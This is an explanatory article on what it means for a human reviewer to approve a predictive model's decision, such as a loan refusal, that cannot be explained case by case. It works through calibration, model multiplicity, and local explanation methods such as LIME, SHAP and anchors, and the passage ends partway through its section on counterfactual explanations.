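# Approving model decisions that cannot be explained case by case

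## What does it mean to approve a decision you cannot explain?

Lenders, welfare agencies, hospitals and online platforms use statistical models to predict, for example, who will repay a loan, which benefit claim contains an error, or which patient will need to come back. These models find patterns in the records of past cases and apply them to new ones. In many organisations, a reviewer, such as a loan officer, caseworker, supervisor or doctor, must approve, change or refuse the model's output before it takes effect. The affected person is the one the decision is about, and an adverse decision is one that goes against them, such as refusing credit or cutting a benefit.

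A model can predict well across thousands of cases even though nobody, including the reviewer, can say why it produced a particular output. If the reviewer signs off anyway, it is unclear what they are vouching for. Much of the confusion arises because "explain" and "can" each have several meanings.

### One lender and one applicant

A hypothetical lender uses a model to predict the chance that an applicant will default, meaning fail to repay, within a year. The model recommends refusal when that chance is above 10%. Every applicant starts at 4%. A short credit history adds 2 percentage points, and a recent missed payment adds 4. Having both adds another 4 points, because the lender's past borrowers with both defaulted more often than the two separate increases would predict.

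| Applicant's record | Predicted risk | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 4% | Approve |
| Short credit history only | 4 + 2 = 6% | Approve |
| Recent missed payment only | 4 + 4 = 8% | Approve |
| Both | 4 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 14% | Refuse |

The applicant has both problems and scores 14%. The lender refuses only applicants who score above 10%, and neither problem alone would have led to a refusal. Adding their separate effects would bring the score only to 10% (4 + 2 + 4). The refusal depends on the other 4 points, which come from having both problems together, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

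Real models have hundreds of inputs and interactions, so nobody can read them the way anyone can read this one. Three hundred yes-or-no facts about a borrower form 44,850 pairs, and each pair or larger combination could carry its own adjustment. In a neural network, the adjustments are spread over thousands or billions of numerical settings that act on one another, rather than listed. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on how financial regulators should handle such models, concludes that nobody can firmly attribute a deep network's output to particular combinations of its inputs. It also cites research that puts the limit of what a person can follow at about seven rules. Full documentation therefore doesn't solve the problem, because a loan officer given every number in the model still wouldn't understand its decisions.

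### What the reviewer learns from a validation report

The score is the number the model gives a case, here 14%. The cutoff is the value at which the outcome changes, here 10%. A higher score here means more risk, whereas many commercial credit scores give higher numbers to safer borrowers. The lender produces the scoring rule by training the model. A modeller sorts a sample of past accounts into good and bad, then works out statistically which facts about the borrowers went with each result.

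FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter from the credit card manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, describes the process. The text dates from March 2007 and covers scorecards much simpler than today's models, but the steps have not changed. A sample normally holds at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, and the modeller has to estimate how the rejected applicants would have behaved. Management later chooses the cutoff, knowing that a higher approval rate brings in more revenue and more bad loans. The data alone cannot determine whether the cutoff should be 8%, 10% or 15%. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call this an ethical decision, because whoever sets the cutoff decides how many mistaken refusals to accept.

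Before the lender uses the model, someone who was not involved in designing it should validate it, or check that it performs as intended. The basic test is to score accounts that the modeller held back from training and compare the predictions with what happened. The Federal Reserve issued the current US guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), jointly with two other bank regulators. It divides validation into three parts: reviewing the model's design and assumptions, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor it once it is in use. The regulators accept that when a model's theory is hard to assess, comparing it with other models may be more practical. They also warn that "material model risk can remain" after rigorous validation.

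The loan officer with the 14% applicant may have a decent report on the model. It might show that default rates climb steadily with the score, that the model is calibrated (of the applicants scored 14%, about 14% defaulted), and that performance has held up since launch. Good performance over many cases makes a refusal statistically defensible, even if no one can explain this particular one. But the report contains nothing about this applicant. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) makes the same point from the philosophy of science. Testing establishes a model's reliability by its track record, whether or not anyone understands how the model works. This lets a bank validate a model it cannot interpret, but it also leaves the reviewer with nothing specific to say about the person refused.

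### What "explain" can mean

Someone who asks the loan officer to explain the refusal may want to know what caused the output. For the invented lender, the sum 4 + 2 + 4 + 4 is a complete answer. This is a local explanation, which describes why a model gave its output in one case. A global explanation, such as the table above, describes how the model behaves across all cases. For models that people cannot read directly, engineers compute both kinds of explanation after the fact, and the quality varies.

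The question may instead be whether the refusal is justified, meaning right or at least permissible. The sum shows how the applicant reached 14%, but not whether 14% is a good enough reason to refuse someone a loan. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons for finding it acceptable. They judge a justification partly by whether it persuades the person who receives it. That test seems too easy for a persuasive speaker to pass. An applicant may never accept a sound refusal and may meekly accept a bad one, so it is safer to judge a justification by whether its reasons support the decision.

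*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) uses two examples to show that explaining a decision is different from justifying it. Doctors are justified in prescribing paracetamol because long experience and trials support its use, though nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. The second example is an imaginary formula for allocating donated organs, which is simple and fully transparent. It weighs all the proper medical factors, then cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Everyone can explain the formula's results, but nobody could defend the sports car rule. The paper distinguishes a motivating reason, which is what actually moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. It holds that justification needs only a normative reason.

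*The Case Against Explainability* (2023), a paper on reason-giving in law, instead treats explanation as part of justification. On this view, whoever justifies a decision names the factors that led to it and then shows why the result is right. The lender's case gives this view some support. Suppose the short-history input mostly picks out recent immigrants. Whether the refusal is permissible might then depend on what drove the score, and a good record of prediction would not settle the question. Paracetamol does not raise this worry, because no way a painkiller might work would be objectionable.

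"Justified" is also ambiguous. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish a decision that is correct about the person from one that is correct given the data and the cutoff. Refusing an applicant who would have defaulted is correct in the first sense. Refusing an applicant whose true risk, given the recorded facts, exceeds the 10% cutoff is correct in the second, even if that applicant would have repaid every instalment. The actual decision can be wrong in both senses, because the lender can only estimate the risk and its records may contain mistakes. A reviewer who says "the refusal was correct" could mean either sense, but the applicant will usually hear a claim about the person.

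The lender might tell the applicant, "We refused your application because you have a short credit history and recently missed a payment." This is true, and the applicant can act on it, but it leaves out the interaction that made the difference and does not justify the 10% cutoff. Tajouri and colleagues find the same gap in their own loan example, in which the applicant learns that their income is below a threshold but not who set the threshold or why. Adding technical detail is a poor remedy. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, draws on European credit law and on work with lawyers who tried explainable AI tools to argue that weights and formulas mean little to a consumer. Górski points out that people expect a judge to set out the facts, the rules and an argument that connects them, not to report which neurons fired during deliberation.

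### Who needs the explanation

Engineers built most explanation methods for themselves, to find bugs and improve their models. Three other audiences matter more for approval, and they want different things at different times.

The reviewer needs an explanation before the decision takes effect, to tell whether this is one of the cases the model gets wrong. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), which lists the audiences that legal rules imply, distinguishes an operator who watches over a system and can stop it from one who must validate every output before anyone acts on it. Loan officers who sign each refusal are in the second position. For the 14% applicant, it helps them to know that the combination made the difference and where the record of the missed payment came from, because then they know what to check.

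The person affected by a decision gets involved only after it is made, usually without statistical training and always without access to the model. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) uses the example of a loan system to distinguish the employee who acts on the output from the applicant, whose data the system uses and who lives with the result. An applicant may want to know what to change before applying again, which researchers call recourse, or may want grounds to contest the refusal and have it withdrawn. These goals require different information. "Wait until your credit history is longer" is decent advice for someone the lender assessed correctly, but it doesn't help someone whose missed payment was a clerical error.

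A court or regulator looks at the decision from outside, often much later, and may care as much about the lender's conduct as about the applicant. It needs evidence about the model as a whole, including whether it treats some groups worse, and about the lender's grounds for acting at the time. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues match global explanations with developers, validators and regulators, and local ones with customers. This division is slightly too simple, because a court hearing one applicant's complaint needs both.

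The burden of proof also shifts between these audiences. Huang and Grote observe that developers and the institutions that use a model have to show that it is reliable. An applicant who contests a single decision has to find the error, with far less information. A lender can therefore fully meet its burden with an excellent validation report while a wrongly refused applicant has no way to prove the mistake.

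### What "can approve" can mean

A loan officer who is asked whether they can approve the refusal might take this as a question about whether they have the information, time and skill to judge the case. That ability does not always depend on understanding the model. An officer who calls the applicant's bank and learns that the payment arrived on time has good grounds to change the outcome without knowing how the model produced the score, because the risk drops to 6% without the missed payment. The case is harder when every record checks out. The officer then has the score, the cutoff, the validation report and perhaps some unease, which the institution may not welcome. The FDIC tells its examiners to expect "considerable caution" when staff depart from a model that works, and considers a high volume of such departures equivalent to having no cutoff. This caution is reasonable because a reviewer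 who overrules a good model on instinct may well make the results worse. However, it leaves some reviewers with formal power to reject the model's output but little encouragement to do so.

The question can also be legal, because a correct refusal is not always enough for the law to accept its approval. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, a study of what records of decisions should contain, notes that European Union courts treat missing or inadequate reasons from a public institution as a defect separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. Private lenders are subject to other rules, which differ between Europe and the United States. Górski compares a bank that uses a credit score to a judge who relies on an expert witness. The judge may nearly always follow the expert in practice, but cannot justify a judgment merely by recording that the expert had decided. Górski would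 hold the bank to the same standard. On that view, an officer could not give "the model said 14%" as the whole reason for a decision.

Finally, the question may be whether it is right to approve the decision. An officer with two minutes for each file might satisfy every legal formality without exercising any judgment. Another might study the case carefully and stay within the law but still do wrong because the 10% cutoff is indefensible. Babic and colleagues give the most permissive answer, that people can trust a model they cannot explain if it is reliable and its use is ethically justifiable. Muralidharan and Savulescu ask for an understanding of why the individual decision is correct, though they too deny that this requires seeing the model's inner workings. The difference matters in practice for the loan officer, because the validation report may be enough to show that the model is reliable,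 but understanding why this applicant should be refused also requires reasoning from the many past borrowers to the one who scored 14%.

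## Why can a model be right on average and still leave one case unsettled?

The loan officer knows from the validation report that the lender's model is calibrated. As a formula, calibration means

P(default | score = s) = s

for every score s that the model gives. Of 1,000 applicants scored 14%, for example, about 140 default and 860 repay.

Refusing all 1,000 applicants can still be sound policy. Suppose the lender earns $100 on each loan that is repaid and loses $900 on each default. Gains and losses cancel out at a default risk of 10%, which is a reason to put the cutoff there. Lending to the whole group would earn $86,000 from the 860 who repay and lose $126,000 on the 140 who default, a net loss of $40,000. But most of the people the lender refuses would have repaid, and the loan officer cannot tell from the score which ones.

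A calibrated model may also be useless. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes an imaginary place where it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who ignores the weather and announces a 50% chance of rain every evening is calibrated. So is one who announces only 0% or 100% and is always right. A lender could likewise be calibrated by assigning every applicant the average default rate.

### One outcome cannot confirm one probability

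Suppose the lender makes an exception and lends to the applicant who scored 14%, which implies an 86% chance of repayment. The score may have been right whether the applicant repays or defaults, but either result is also compatible with a risk of 5% or 40%. If the lender refuses the loan, it learns even less, because it can't see whether the applicant would have repaid.

The only way to test the 14% is to look at other people, and someone has to decide which people. The applicant belongs to many groups, such as people with a short credit history, people of the same age and people in the same trade, and each group has its own default rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Dawid's example is a man called Sam, whose risk of dying in the next 12 months depends on whether a statistician compares him with others of his age, others of his age who smoke, or a still narrower group.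 Adding detail doesn't settle the question, because the group shrinks until only Sam is left.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) reasonably challenges the common view that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone who gets it. It argues that belonging to a group with a 14% default rate is not enough, without further argument, to give an applicant a 14% risk. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as things people construct, and denies that the reference class problem is really a problem. That may answer the philosophical worry, but a loan officer still has to make a decision about an applicant who is a 9% risk in one group and a 19% risk in another.

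Dawid also tries the reverse approach, starting with forecasts for individuals and asking what tests they should pass. The forecasts should match the outcomes overall and within any subset that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test, their forecasts must converge as cases accumulate. But this result holds only in the long run. Anyone could change the forecasts for a few people without failing the test, so the test never determines the figure for one applicant. The right figures also depend on the information used, so a lender that starts to record job changes will need new ones.

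Dawid concludes that "there are no such things" as objective individual risks. Dawid advises giving a forecast about one person limited trust, and only if the forecaster's other forecasts have held up. More detail about a person makes a forecast sharper but harder to test, so Dawid suggests that a statute could list the characteristics that count. Anyone who thought the list left out something important about them could then appeal.

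### What a model can be tested for

When a model uses hundreds of inputs, every borrower's record is unique, so there is no group of identical people whose default rate the score could represent. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposes a different standard, drawn from computer science. The test uses a file of past applicants and a copy in which a weighted coin toss replaces each real outcome, so that someone scored 14% "defaults" with a 14% chance. The model passes if an auditor cannot tell the real file from the copy, within a small tolerance.

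How hard this test is to pass depends on what the auditor can see. The paper sets out four levels of access: the outcomes alone, the outcomes with the scores, the ability to query the model about other people, and the code itself. For an auditor who sees outcomes and scores, passing means being calibrated within many subgroups at once, a property called multicalibration. A model may have to be far more complex to satisfy auditors who can query it or read its code. Dwork and colleagues treat this as a scientific reason to let auditors query the risk tools that courts use, instead of showing them only past predictions.

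A model can pass a test of whether its scores are right on average and still be wrong about every person's risk. Suppose half of all applicants are certain to default, the other half are certain to repay, and no feasible calculation can tell them apart. A model that scores everyone 50% would pass, although each applicant's true risk is either 0% or 100%.

### Two equally good models, opposite decisions

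The lender now looks at 200 applicants scored at a 14% risk of default, of whom 28 default, and considers adding one more input. An "address model" would add whether the applicant moved house in the past year, and a "job model" would add whether they changed jobs. Together, the two inputs divide the applicants into four groups of 50.

| Past year | Applicants | Defaults | Address model | Job model |
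|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither moved nor changed jobs | 50 | 2 (4%) | 9%, approve | 9%, approve |
| Changed jobs only | 50 | 7 (14%) | 9%, approve | 19%, refuse |
| Moved only | 50 | 7 (14%) | 19%, refuse | 9%, approve |
| Both | 50 | 12 (24%) | 19%, refuse | 19%, refuse |

The address model separates the 100 people who stayed put, 9 of whom default, from the 100 who moved, 19 of whom default. The job model splits the same 200 people by whether they kept the same job, and gets the same numbers. Both models are calibrated, and both would have the lender approve 100 people with 9 defaults among them, so they are equally accurate. Yet they lead to opposite decisions for 100 of the 200 applicants. For example, someone who moved but kept the same job is approved under the job model and refused under the address model.

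Model multiplicity means that models with similar overall accuracy can disagree about an individual case. Developers arrive at different models through their choice of inputs, training data and settings, and even through the random numbers that start the training. Researchers call the models that are about as accurate as the best one the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

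The lender can make some progress by checking the people the models disagree about. For the 50 who only moved, the address model predicts 19% and the job model 9%, but 14% defaulted. Both models are wrong about this subgroup even though each is calibrated overall. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) proves more generally that if two models differ substantially about many people, the disputed cases can be used to improve at least one of them. The lender could use both inputs, which would give it the four rates in the table and put both middle cells above the cutoff.

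That doesn't establish any one person's risk, as the paper acknowledges. Seven defaults among 50 people are compatible with a long-run default rate between about 7% and 26%, a range that includes the 10% cutoff. Each additional input divides people into smaller groups, which widens the range.

### How many decisions depend on the choice of model

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced two measures that later work still uses. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one rival model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer switched to a single rival. They tested both measures on records of 5,380 people from COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. The models they used were simple ones that add up weighted facts about a person,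 and the best was wrong about a third of the time. Among rivals at most one percentage point less accurate, one would have changed 17% of the predictions, and 44% of people would have received a different prediction from at least one. Across eight criminal justice datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

More accurate models have less room to disagree. If two models give opposite yes-or-no predictions about someone, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. For COMPAS, that limit is about 66%, far above the 17% disagreement found.

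Ambiguity can also affect some groups more than others. On COMPAS data about violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues found ambiguity of 73% for African Americans and 37% for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which studied risk scores instead of yes-or-no predictions, found ambiguity of 98% for Hispanic people on rearrest data, compared with 39% for African Americans and 49% for white people. A lender would have to measure this for its own applicants, because the pattern differs from one analysis to the next.

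Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) point out in *Model Multiplicity* that when many models are equally accurate, a developer can choose one for its fairness or simplicity without losing accuracy. But the existence of the other models makes it harder to justify a refusal to someone whom one of them would have treated better. A 2025 survey of the field, *Systemizing Multiplicity*, found that many studies still did not engage with real-world settings.

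*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, the tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo built 78 similarly accurate models from records of about 17,500 releases, then tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 models gave the same result for nearly 70% of these people, and two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about people close to the cutoff. There was much less disagreement than in the COMPAS results, even though the models gave quite different weights to the same facts. Singh and Castillo suggest this is partly because they required every model to lower the score for progress in rehabilitation and to keep error rates similar across groups.

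The gap between 70% and 91% shows how much the result depends on the measure. Ambiguity counts a person even if only one model in 78 gives a different prediction, so it tends to rise as researchers compare more models. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) found conflicting predictions for 48% of people in a COMPAS dataset when they compared 500 models, and for 52% when they compared over two million. A high ambiguity figure can therefore include many people who get the same prediction from almost every model.

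Disagreement was much more common in the other real-world study, partly because it used a finer scale. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes two models built for a selective American university to predict which applicants it would admit. One learned from a single year of past applications and the other from two, but they were otherwise the same. Their overall accuracy was close, but they put 73% of 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Across all applicants, the two rankings differed by about one and a half tenths on average.

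### Averaging, abstaining and choosing the kinder model

The most common remedy is to train many models and average their scores. In the lender's example, averaging the address and job models gives 14% for both middle cells, so the lender refuses everyone in them. It approves only the 50 people with neither change, 2 of whom default, and makes $3,000, compared with $1,000 using either model alone. Averaging removes the dependence on one arbitrary choice of model, but applicants in the middle cells may not feel that it has helped them, since they are all refused.

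Averaging a few models may not settle a case. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, point out that two small sets of models, trained in the same way, can have averages on opposite sides of the cutoff for the same case. The averages become more stable as the sets grow, but large sets are often too expensive.

Another option is to let the model abstain, so that a person decides the unstable cases. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) measures stability by self-consistency, the chance that two models trained on different samples of the data give the same prediction for a person. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a method that averages models and withholds a prediction when it would be arbitrary. Banerjee and colleagues propose a test that combines the average score's distance from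 the cutoff with how much each model's score moves when the input changes slightly. In their experiments, checking several models together let through far fewer errors than checking one, with a moderate increase in the cases sent to a person.

Abstaining has two weaknesses. Models can all agree on a wrong answer, and no test of agreement will catch those errors. The calculations by Banerjee and colleagues also assume that the human expert gets every referred case right. But the lender would be sending 100 of its 200 applicants to loan officers who may know nothing about them beyond what the models used.

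A developer can also search the Rashomon set for a model that does less harm. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that organisations using algorithms in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to look for less discriminatory models. Being less discriminatory is a good reason to prefer one model to another, but it may leave more than one to choose from. When Marx and colleagues narrowed the COMPAS models to those that were also nearly the best on a measure of fairness between groups, 102 were left.

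Singh and Castillo give each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces. They compare this to the legal principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favour. On the 2019 releases, this rule was right about 71% of people, compared with about 65% for single models fitted only for accuracy. It wrongly labelled 28% of those who did not reoffend as likely to reoffend, down from 43%. It also missed 31% of those who did, up from 17%, which puts the public at greater risk.

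Part of the gain comes from an imbalance in the training data. More than half of the people in that data had reoffended, compared with 29% of those released in 2019, so the models probably scored people too high, and taking the lowest score corrected for that. The lender's data has no such imbalance. If the lender used the lower of its two scores, it would approve 150 people, 16 of them would default, and it would lose $1,000. Leniency leaves someone worse off, and the case for it is stronger when the alternative is prison than when it is a refused loan.

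### When the arbitrariness may be harmless

Some of this arbitrariness may not matter much. If disagreements cluster around the cutoff, as they did in Catalonia, the people affected are close cases, which any cutoff would treat somewhat arbitrarily. Variety between lenders can also help, because an applicant refused by one lender's model may be approved by another's. If every lender used the same model, the same people would be refused everywhere.

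The best evidence that people can keep differences between models' scores from changing decisions comes from the university studied by Lee and colleagues. For each application, a random draw determined which model's score the admissions officers saw. Where the two scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the margin of error allows an effect of about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an effect of that size would change their chances by about a quarter.

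The admissions officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university set no cutoff on the score. A loan officer who has little besides the score, and whose employer discourages departing from it, is much less able to offset an arbitrary difference. For the applicant who only moved house, the choice between the address model and the job model decides the outcome.

### What a reviewer could be shown

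Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a figure simple enough to put on a loan officer's screen. The conflict ratio for a case is

conflict ratio = (number of models on the smaller side) ÷ (total number of models)

and it runs from 0, when every model gives the same answer, to 0.5, when they split evenly. If 88 of 200 models would approve an applicant and 112 would refuse, the ratio is 0.44. The lender can calculate it for a new applicant before anyone knows whether they will repay. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that organisations not rely on the model alone when the ratio is high, and bring in a person.

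The ratio is only as reliable as the set of models used to calculate it. In a test on artificial data where the right answer was known, comparing 10,000 models trained on the same sample missed much of the conflict, while comparing 200 models trained on varied samples revealed nearly all of it. A ratio above zero proves that a comparably accurate model would decide the case differently, but a ratio of zero may mean only that the developer did not search widely enough or searched only one type of model.

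A loan officer would need a little more information to use the ratio well. The range of scores would show whether the models differ by one point or ten. The default rate among the most similar past applicants, along with the number of applicants, would show how limited the evidence is. For someone who only moved house, that would be 7 out of 50. The officer would also benefit from knowing which input makes the models disagree, because they can check whether the applicant really moved.

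An applicant's outcome can be uncertain even when every model gives the same score. If all 200 models put an applicant's risk of default at 14%, the conflict ratio is zero and the refusal doesn't depend on which model the lender picked. But about 86 in every 100 people with that score would have repaid.

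## How do local methods explain a single decision?

The loan officer may know how well the model predicts and how often rival models produce the same result, but not why this applicant scored 14%. A local explanation is meant to provide that reason. To compute one, engineers edit facts in the applicant's record, run the model again and see how the output changes.

LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations all work by altering the record and observing how the model's output changes. They differ in which altered records they use and how they summarise the results. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) separates "why" questions, about the factors that led to a decision, from "why not" questions, about what would have changed it. Counterfactual explanations address "why not" questions, and the other three methods address "why" questions.

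The invented lender is a good test case because anyone can read its rule. The rule starts at 4% and adds 2 points for a short credit history, 4 for a recent missed payment, and another 4 when both apply.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply on cases similar to the one being explained.

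The software first describes the case as a set of components that are present or absent, such as the words in a message or the two problems on the applicant's record. It creates altered versions with some components removed, and runs the model on each. Every version gets a weight, which shrinks with its distance from the real case. The software then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, by making this total as small as possible:

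Σ closeness(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the real model's output for the altered version z, and g(z) is the simple model's output. Limiting the number of components keeps the result short enough to read.

There are only four possible versions of the lender's applicant. Suppose an engineer runs the model on each one once and halves that version's weight for every fact changed from the original. The best fit starts at 2.2 and adds 4.7 for a short history and 6.7 for a missed payment.

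| Version of the record | Weight | Real score | Simple model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both problems (the real applicant) | 1 | 14% | 13.6% |
| Recent missed payment only | 0.5 | 8% | 8.9% |
| Short credit history only | 0.5 | 6% | 6.9% |
| Neither problem | 0.25 | 4% | 2.2% |

The loan officer would see the two weights, 6.7 and 4.7. They roughly describe how the score responds to each fact near this applicant, but they are not the numbers in the lender's rule. A weighted sum has no term for the interaction, so the fit spreads the extra 4 points over both weights and gets all four scores slightly wrong. The weights also depend on what the engineer counts as close. If each changed fact cuts how much a version counts to a tenth, the weights become 7.6 and 5.6. If all four versions count equally, the weights become 6 and 4.

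LIME is most useful for detecting when a model relies on something it shouldn't. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the messages held back from training. LIME showed that the model relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with either subject. A loan officer who saw an application's file number near the top of LIME's list of influential features would have a similar reason to hold off on approving the model's decision.

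There may be no weighted sum that describes a model faithfully if its output is highly nonlinear even close to the case. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, raise a different problem for lenders. A lender usually explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with someone it would approve. That person's record may be so different that a description of the model's behaviour near the applicant does not apply to it.

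### SHAP

SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", divides a score exactly among the facts in the record. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among players who earned them together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the model's inputs as the players and its output as the winnings. Each input's share is the amount it adds when it joins the others, averaged over every order in which the inputs could join:

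φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out input i, including the empty group. There are n inputs in total, and |S| is the number in S. The value v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest take their values from comparison data. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the n inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

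The lender's model has two inputs, which can be ordered in two ways, and each order counts for half. The comparison is an applicant with neither problem, who scores 4%.

- If the short history joins first, it raises the score from 4% to 6%, and the missed payment then raises it from 6% to 14%. They add 2 and 8 points.
- If the missed payment joins first, it raises the score from 4% to 8%, and the short history then raises it from 8% to 14%. They add 4 and 6 points.

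The averages are 4 points for the short history and 6 for the missed payment, and they add up to the 10-point gap between the two applicants. Each fact gets its own effect plus half of the interaction. Nair and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, derive the same equal split directly for models in which pairs of inputs interact.

Lundberg and Lee show that among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, one for each input, only Shapley's formula has three properties. First, the shares add up to the exact output. Second, an absent input gets a share of zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's share does not fall. The LIME fit above lacks the first property, since its numbers add up to 13.6% for the applicant instead of 14%.

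This proof is a good reason to prefer SHAP once someone has chosen the comparison, but it doesn't help with that choice. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with its average applicant instead. Of all its applicants, 30% have a short history and 20% have a recent missed payment, and neither problem makes the other more likely, so 6% have both. The average score, or base, is then

4 + (0.30 × 2) + (0.20 × 4) + (0.06 × 4) = 5.64%

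Giving everyone a short history would raise the average to 7.6%, and giving everyone a missed payment instead would raise it to 9.8%. The short history therefore adds 1.96 percentage points if counted first and 4.2 if counted second, an average of 3.08. The missed payment adds 4.16 or 6.4, an average of 5.28. The applicant and the model have not changed, but the shares are smaller because some of the people in the comparison have the same problems.

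A SHAP value is a share of the difference between this applicant's score and someone else's. The loan officer can use it to see which facts account for that difference and which records to check first. A fact's share can differ from how much the score would change without that fact. The missed payment has a share of 6 points, but without it the score would drop by 8, from 14% to 6%, because the interaction would disappear too.

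The formula also doesn't include the cutoff. With a cutoff of 15%, the lender would approve this applicant, but the SHAP values would be the same. The values don't show why people default. They would be the same whether missed payments lead to default or losing a job leads to both, and even if this applicant's missed payment were a clerical error.

### Anchors

An anchor is an if-then rule, made from facts in the case, that almost guarantees the model's output whatever the other facts are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed the method in *Anchors* because people shown a LIME explanation cannot tell which other cases it applies to. Two numbers describe a rule A:

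precision(A) = P(the model gives the same output | A holds)

coverage(A) = P(A holds)

Ribeiro and colleagues require a rule to have a precision of at least 95%, and among the rules that meet this threshold they prefer the one with the greatest coverage. Their search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it tests the candidates on sampled cases and keeps the best few.

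In the same mix of applicants as before, the lender's model refuses 6% of all applicants and 30% of those with a recent missed payment. It refuses everyone in that second group who also has a short credit history. The anchor is therefore "short credit history and recent missed payment", with a precision of 100% and a coverage of 6%. For an approved applicant with neither problem, "no recent missed payment" is enough, with a precision of 100% and a coverage of 80%.

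From this, the loan officer learns that the refusal required both problems together, which the LIME weights and SHAP values do not show. The officer also learns that anyone else with these two problems will get the same answer, and can judge whether the lender would defend that policy. In a test on loans from the website Lending Club, Ribeiro and colleagues found that their model predicted a bad loan for nearly anyone whose FICO score, a common commercial credit score, was 649 or less.

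An anchor's precision measures how well its rule agrees with the model, not whether borrowers repay. The lender's anchor is 100% precise even though 86% of the people it covers would repay. The anchor also doesn't specify what happens to people outside the rule, and it doesn't rank the rule's conditions.

Anchors are least helpful near the cutoff, where small changes in other facts can flip the output. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000 a year. The anchor needed nine of the twelve facts on record about him, so it did little more than describe him. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be better in such cases.

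In a study comparing anchors with LIME, 26 students with some training in machine learning predicted what a model would do with new cases, and could answer "I don't know". On income data, students who had seen one anchor made predictions for only 43% of cases, but all of those predictions were right. Students who had seen one LIME explanation made predictions for 89% of cases, and 68% of those were right. After a second explanation, the two groups were about equally accurate on this data. On data about reoffending, accuracy was about equal after one explanation, but after two it was 96% with anchors and 73% with LIME. Anchors seem to make people more careful not to apply an explanation too widely, though the study was small and did not test whether anyone could spot a wrong decision.

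### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the record that would have changed the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone refused a loan with an income of £30,000 who would have received it with £45,000. The ideal explanation uses the smallest such change. To find it, the software looks for an altered record x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

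λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the altered record's score, f(x′), is from the desired score, y′, and the second measures how far the altered record is from the real one, x. The software raises λ, which gives the first part more weight, until the score is close enough. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, point out that practical searches may miss the smallest change. They call a record that gets a different outcome, whether or not the change is the smallest possible, a "weak" counterfactual.

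The search is easy for the lender's applicant because changing either of two facts would lead to approval. Without the missed payment the score is 6%, and without the short history it is 8%, both below the 10% cutoff.

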